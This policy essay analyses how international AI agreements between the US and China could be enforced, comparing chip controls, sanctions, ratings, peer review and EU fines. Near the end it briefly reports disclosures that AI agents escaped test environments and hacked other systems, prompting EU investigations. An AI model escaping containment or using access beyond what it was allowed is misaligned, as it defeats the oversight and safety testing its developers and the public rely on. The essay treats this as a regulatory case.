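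Security concerns affected who took part and what they discussed. China was not in the early testing group, negotiators left military AI out of the UN bodies, and the United States moved its most consequential decisions to export-control offices. Security concerns may also have prevented a stronger forum from forming. There would be no votes or resignations to record in a forum that never formed, so the small number of withdrawals does not prove that the framing did no harm.

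The incident channel is the best evidence that security framing can also encourage cooperation. Fear of accidents and misunderstandings gave two rivals a reason to talk, and the government that proposed the channel had previously rejected the UN panel. But fear can't be the whole explanation, because officials had similar worries in 2024 and the Geneva talks produced no results. The trade relationship was one thing that had changed by 2026. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes a truce, a joint Board of Trade and three leaders' meetings in a single year, with AI as one item among several.

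The trade truce runs until 10 January 2027, and the leaders expect to meet again in Miami in December. If the incident channel kept working after the truce collapsed, shared fear would probably be sustaining the channel. If the channel stopped when the trade talks did, it would look more like a by-product of the truce.

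## Economic and reputational penalties in an AI agreement

The incident channel that the United States and China agreed on in 2026 has no penalty for a government that stays silent. Researchers have proposed much deeper agreements that would limit how companies train and release AI models. Several of these researchers expect the penalties to come through trade or finance, so their plans depend on governments being able to apply those penalties to a technology that governments regard as vital to their security.

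### Enforcement in the published proposals

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes using trade to enforce AI rules. An International AI Organization would certify countries rather than companies. To earn a certificate, a country might have to license large training runs, the companies that carry them out, and data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips. Certified countries would refuse to import goods made with AI from uncertified countries, and could also refuse to export chips to those countries.

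The plan borrows from aviation. A UN agency audits how well each country oversees its airlines but can't ground the airlines itself. The US aviation regulator can bar a country's airlines from operating in the United States if the country falls short of the agency's standards. China and the EU have related policies.

Trager and colleagues also tried to solve a common problem with penalties, which is that each government would rather let others bear the cost of imposing them. In the stronger version of their plan, a country could be certified only if it had written the trade restrictions into its own law. Governments would then have to act together to avoid enforcement, much as WTO members must now agree unanimously to stop a retaliation request. Trager and colleagues admit that this version would take more political will to launch and could unravel if a major market left.

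The plan covers only civilian AI, which it defines as everything except AI built under the direct authority of the state for sensitive purposes such as defence or intelligence. The rationale is that civilian rules should be easier to agree on, which is plausible. But the definition depends on who is in charge, not on what a model can do. A government that saw its leading laboratory as a security asset could put the next training run under its defence ministry. The run would then fall outside the regime, and no trade penalty would follow because nobody would have broken a rule.

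*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviewed proposals published since 2023 and recommended a "conditional" treaty. Developers who used more than a set amount of computing power to train a model would face audits of the model, their information security and their management. A network of national AI safety institutes could pause development if the risks were unacceptable. Such a pause is closer to a regulator's stop order than to a trade penalty, and it would work only if the developer's own government let it stand.

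Any penalty needs a violation that outsiders can recognise. The proposals that Scholefield and colleagues reviewed set the threshold for regulating a model at anywhere from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ arithmetic operations in training, a ten-thousandfold range. The threshold would also have to change as developers learned to do more with less computing. One proposal has members review it at least once a year, while other researchers favour changes every couple of months. If each change needed consensus, a single member could block it, as Russia has done with updates to the Wassenaar lists. Penalties based on safety tests would be easier to dispute than those based on a computing threshold, since Britain's AI institute has said that its tests can't certify a system as safe.

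Detecting a violation is a separate problem. In a 2025 report, Mauricio Baker and co-authors described six largely independent ways to verify rules on large-scale AI work while keeping its details confidential. They include security features built into chips, monitoring devices attached to them, and programmes for whistleblowers. Engineers have yet to build or thoroughly test many of these technologies. If they worked, they would raise the chance of detection and so reduce the penalty an agreement needs.

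*A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* (Martin and Kelly, 2026) argues that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for both the United States and China. Even if it is, an agreement may still need penalties, because each side might do better by cheating, as in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, accepts that perfect verification is impossible. She wants cheating to be detectable and damaging enough to the cheater that compliance makes strategic sense. She proposes that the two governments agree in advance on warning signs, such as rapid growth in the amount of AI research that AI does by itself. When these signs appeared, certain development steps would slow or stop.

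In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib (2026) expect China to reject any slowdown that leaves it permanently in second place. They want the United States to be ready to use "the threat of throttling" to win a mutual deal. That threat would press China to join an agreement rather than penalize it for breaking one. Drezner's work on sanctions suggests that a rival would be reluctant to give in.

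### Six tools compared

The table gives a rough judgement of how each tool would work. A "third country" here is one that does not lead in AI.

| Tool | Could a government that treats AI as a security matter use or accept it? | Effect on a rival power | Effect on a third country | Effect on a company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denying chips or market access | Yes, but it may already be doing so for other reasons | Weak where access is already gone | Strong if it depends on imports | Strong if it needs the market |
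| General sanctions | Yes, though at high cost against a major trading partner | Weak to moderate | Moderate to strong | Strong unless its government supports it |
| Ratings and blacklists | Yes for published rules, hardly for secret programmes | Weak | Moderate | Uncertain |
| Peer review | Probably, for civilian rules | Weak as a penalty, useful as a source of information | Moderate | Indirect |
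| Technical and financial help | Yes, if it gives away no sensitive methods | Weak | Moderate to strong | Moderate |
| Fines on companies | Yes for foreign companies, less willingly for its own | Very weak | Weak | Moderate, if the fine is large compared with the gain |

### Chips as a penalty or a reward

A penalty works by lowering what a state gets from cheating relative to what it gets from complying. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a year's supply of American chips is worth 10 to China and American officials think selling them reduces US security by 6.

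Under a complete ban, China gets no chips whether it complies or cheats, so the ban does nothing to enforce an AI agreement. To create a penalty, the United States would have to sell chips for as long as China complied. By cheating, China would then lose chips it values at 10, but the sales would reduce American security by 6 in every year that the agreement worked. The United States would accept this only if Chinese compliance and the income from sales were together worth more than 6. If China came to prefer its own chips and valued the American ones at only 2, the penalty for cheating would fall to 2.

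Under a partial ban, a country can still threaten to withhold whatever it still allows, but each new security control leaves it less to withhold. Until November 2026, for example, the United States could have threatened to stop Chinese companies from renting advanced chips in other countries. It has now restricted those rentals for security reasons, so it can no longer use that threat to enforce an agreement.

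The American decisions to allow some chip sales show that a government can relax a security control. In August 2025, Trump allowed some sales by Nvidia and its competitor AMD in exchange for 15% of the revenue, after first asking for 20% (Bauerle Danzman 2026, *A Strategy of Extraction*). The head of the export-control bureau later pressed his staff to approve H200 sales faster, according to The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*.

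A House committee later released the licensing records. EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) reports that more than 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips were licensed between December 2025 and May 2026. Almost 580,000 of them were Nvidia's, according to a Washington Post report quoted in Political Wire's *Officials Approved Sale of 580,000 Nvidia Chips to China* (2026).

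But the records marked the chips "Approved, not shipped". In *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal*, Li (2026) found in July that deliveries were still negligible. Some chips got through later. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that several large Chinese internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 H200s, and that Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips to China in the quarter ending in late October. Around 600,000 more sat in Hong Kong because Beijing had withheld approval for large-scale imports. Beijing wanted to reduce China's dependence on American technology, even though Chinese companies needed more computing power.

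On 17 November, Nvidia said it had stopped shipping these chips to China but did not explain why. Its chair said that "national security dynamics are making major changes in our marketplace", as Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) reports.

The H200 sales are an imperfect test, because the United States asked for money and security conditions and did not tie the sales to an AI agreement. They still suggest that security thinking weakened this tool mostly by making China reluctant to buy. Washington was willing to sell, but Beijing did not want its companies to rely on a supplier that a rival government could cut off. The American controls had given Beijing good reason to fear a cutoff, though China would probably have wanted its own chip industry anyway. A promise of chips might be more persuasive if Beijing expected the supply to last, but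 the United States could threaten a cutoff as a penalty only if it kept the ability to impose one.

A chip keeps working for years after delivery, so a seller that ships a million at once has little left to withhold. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American think tank, suggested limiting the number of H200 chips and using each shipment as leverage. It compared this to American chip sales in the Middle East, where a big announcement led to a "slow drip of exports".

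Chips look more useful as a reward for third countries, many of which have no comparable supply of their own. The United Arab Emirates, for example, agreed to terms for its American chips. According to CEPA, a Washington think tank, US officials said the country would match its investment at home with investment in American AI infrastructure, and American cloud companies would own and run most of the computing. An AI agreement could attach safety conditions to chip sales in the same way. The main risk is that buyers who dislike the conditions could turn to Chinese suppliers as Chinese chips improve.

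### Market access and general sanctions

The United States and China already have little access to each other's markets for AI models, so neither has much to withdraw as a penalty. Tech Policy Press notes that China has not approved any American models and that American companies officially block Chinese users. Many Chinese researchers used American models anyway through foreign proxies, and the Chinese authorities tolerated it. Recently, those authorities told users to uninstall Anthropic's models, saying that security flaws allowed American surveillance. American authorities were also moving towards restrictions.

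The import ban that Trager and colleagues propose would reach much further, because it applies to ordinary goods. Companies increasingly use AI to design products and run factories, so a strict ban could stop a large share of an uncertified country's exports, which could worry even China. The ban would also be hard to distinguish from general sanctions, and the importing countries would pay much of the cost.

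General sanctions would hurt both countries. China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* points out that the United States and China depend on each other economically. Several large American chipmakers earned more revenue in China than at home, and Beijing could retaliate with its own export controls. In April 2025 the two governments raised tariffs on each other above 100%, and China restricted exports of rare earths, metals that many industries need. They agreed to a truce about a month later.

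Both governments can impose broad economic penalties, and have done so over ordinary trade disputes. Such penalties are hard to keep up when each country can hurt the other so badly. Using them over a suspected AI violation would also endanger the trade talks that led to the incident channel.

Sanctions on a single company are less costly than broader sanctions for the country that imposes them. They can cut the company off from suppliers, banks and customers, but a government that considers it important may keep it in business. Huawei lost access to many American parts after 2019 and has since become one of China's main makers of AI chips.

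### Ratings, peer review and help

In *I helped design the system that brought down ISIS financing*, Wagman (2026) proposes a regime like the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), where she once chaired a group on risk. Panels of experts from the public and private sectors would assess whether states and companies achieved agreed safety outcomes. Those that did would gain trust and market access, and the others would face rising costs. She considers an understanding between the United States and China essential but thinks only a wider group, such as the G20, could put lasting pressure on countries.

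The countries on FATF's lists are mostly weaker states. When FATF added Kenya and Namibia in February 2024, 12 of the 21 countries on its grey list were in Sub-Saharan Africa, according to RUSI's *The FATF Gains Momentum in Breaking Africa's Cycle of Grey Listing*. The same pattern would be a serious fault in an AI regime, since very few companies outside the United States and China train the most advanced models. The Responsible AI Institute otherwise recommends FATF as a model, but it doubts that FATF's system of assessments and lists would transfer easily to AI safety.

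Companies are easier to rate than secret state programmes. The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, publishes safety grades for leading AI developers, and in July 2025 the best grade was a C+. There is little evidence so far that the grades have changed what companies do. The grades would probably have more influence if insurers or government buyers used them, much as FATF's influence depends on governments believing that a listing will scare off banks.

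Peer review has worked between rivals on the civilian side of a dangerous technology. The United States, Russia and China all belong to the Convention on Nuclear Safety, under which members report on their civilian nuclear power plants, but not their weapons programmes, and question each other's reports. Members of an AI agreement could likewise review how governments oversee commercial developers. They would learn little about a secret project this way, and they would need some other tool to punish a violation.

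*Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), a World Internet Conference report led by a Chinese scientist and a Cambridge researcher, criticises export controls as zero-sum. It draws useful lessons for AI from nuclear inspections combined with technical help, and from binding rulings on trade disputes. The report is not government policy, but it suggests that some Chinese experts would find compliance checks under the UN easier to accept than American control of chips.

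Technical help is most useful where a country wants to comply but can't. After a UN aviation audit of Kyrgyzstan in 2016, experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States trained local staff. Trager and colleagues propose letting countries without an AI regulator ask the international organisation to monitor companies for them. But the United States and China can afford their own regulators, so withdrawing help would be a small penalty for them. Helping a rival could also reveal how an advanced system works.

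### Fines on companies

Since August 2026, the European Commission has had the power to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their access to the EU market and fine their providers. The Next Web reported that the maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

A company with a turnover of €50 billion would risk a fine of at most €1.5 billion. If it saw a 50% chance of being caught, the maximum fine would deter it only if it expected to gain less than €750 million from the violation. A lead of a few months over competitors could easily be worth more. Losing access to the European market could cost it much more than the fine.

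Bloomberg reported on 4 December 2026 that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI, perhaps that month. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents escaped from test environments and hacked other systems. Hacking by AI is an obvious subject for security agencies, but a market regulator was preparing to investigate it. Security concerns therefore don't automatically take such cases away from ordinary regulators, at least in the EU.

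A plan to investigate does not show that fines change behaviour, and the Commission may face a legal obstacle. The Next Web reported in October that some lawyers believe the law's research exemption covers this kind of testing. If they are right, the Commission would lose its power because of a research exemption rather than a security one.

The case also shows how penalties can discourage disclosure. The Commission was reacting to incidents that the companies had disclosed themselves, and other companies may conclude that it is safer to say nothing. Regulators can reduce this problem by punishing concealment much more heavily than an honestly reported accident.

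Governments sometimes defend their companies against foreign fines. In September 2025, Trump threatened a trade investigation after the European Commission fined Google almost €3 billion over online advertising. That dispute had little to do with security. A government would have an even stronger motive to protect a company whose models it used for defence.

Companies can also avoid EU fines by keeping products out of the EU. In 2024, Meta said it would not release some of its new models there because of uncertainty about regulation. Fines therefore work best on companies that want European customers, and they would do little to stop a state laboratory or a military contractor with no business in Europe.

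### How security framing could help

Trade agreements rarely allow inspections as strict as those under the Chemical Weapons Convention. Governments accepted strict inspections mainly because they feared weapons. If they saw AI only as an industry, they might never agree to inspections or binding limits.

Some advocates of an agreement therefore make their case on national security grounds. An article in Lawfare argues that the closer two powers are in a contest for military technology, the more sense a truce makes. If both obtained transformative AI at about the same time, neither could use it to dominate the other. *The US and China cannot slow the AI race* (University of Technology Sydney, 2026) aims more modestly to make the race safer without slowing it, and appeals to an American security interest that does not depend on trusting China.

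Recent American policy offers some support for this view. According to Perry World House's *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0*, the Trump administration attacked international work on AI governance but narrowed the work on safety institutes and standards instead of ending it. The work that survived was mostly on cybersecurity and alignment (making AI systems do what people intend), where catastrophic harm could threaten national security, while bias and privacy lost priority. The security argument seems to have protected some cooperation that the administration might otherwise have dropped.

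A close race makes a truce more valuable, but it also makes cheating more tempting, because even a small secret advance could put one side ahead. The two sides would therefore need good verification, which governments that see AI as a military secret may refuse to allow.

Security framing would also change which penalty mattered most. Arms agreements have usually relied on each side's freedom to start building weapons again if the other cheats. In an agreement to slow AI development, each side could likewise threaten to resume at full speed. That threat needs no court or trade ban, and a government that treats AI as a security matter could easily make it. But carrying it out would end the restraint the agreement was meant to secure, so the parties would still need milder penalties for violations such as a late report or a badly run test.

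### Designs that keep milder tools usable

One way to protect technical cooperation is to separate it from bargaining. Brookings, a Washington think tank, has proposed that American and Chinese government experts meet regularly to discuss how to assess and reduce the risks of AI models. The experts would exchange information and research without demanding concessions, and any talks on export controls would take place elsewhere. Unofficial dialogues already work in a similar way. China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* describes one between Brookings and Tsinghua University that began in 2019 and has held twelve rounds. According to the paper, such contacts have survived because they never depended on support from national leaders.

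However, the dialogue may have survived partly because it had so little power. If a technical body's findings could lead to trade penalties, governments would have good reason to control who attended and what they said. Security agencies could also restrict an official body without closing it, as the Paris School would expect. The separation would be more convincing if the experts only established facts and a different body decided the penalties, but the experts' findings would still be politically sensitive.

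Confidential reporting would make it safer for governments to share evidence. Trager and colleagues suggest copying the precautions that the International Atomic Energy Agency takes with intelligence, such as limiting access to a few staff and punishing leaks. A state could also recommend a safety standard without revealing the technical discovery behind it. Trager and colleagues concede that countries with the most advanced AI would probably still withhold some information.

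Other members might not take a standard on trust, as the NSA found with its Simon and Speck ciphers. Confidentiality also weakens public criticism, even if the organisation publishes its conclusions and keeps only the evidence private.

Negotiators could also limit the military exception to particular facilities or systems used exclusively by the armed forces, instead of exempting every matter "related to" national security. Governments could report the total computing power they had exempted without describing how they used it. Other members would then notice if a country moved a large share of its AI work into the exempt category.

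One objection to exempting military work is that it may be the most dangerous work. Companies and armies can use the same models, so a narrow legal definition may not match any real technical boundary. Disclosing even total computing power could help a rival estimate a country's military strength. Governments that refused to disclose it would push for a wider exemption, and strict terms might keep them from joining.

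Staged responses would let members treat an honest mistake differently from deliberate cheating. An AI organisation could begin with private questions and offers of help, then publish a finding, suspend a member's voting rights and finally recommend trade restrictions. Each step would give the government a chance to correct the problem before it had to defend itself in public. Members could agree on the steps in advance so they would not have to build a new coalition for every violation.

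But these steps take time. The members of the chemical weapons treaty took years to suspend Syria's voting rights, whereas a company can train an advanced model in months. Automatic pauses would be faster, and Wagman's warning signs could trigger them before a model became dangerous. But a false alarm could stop a legitimate project while a rival's continued, and governments that fear falling behind would probably demand the power to overrule a pause.
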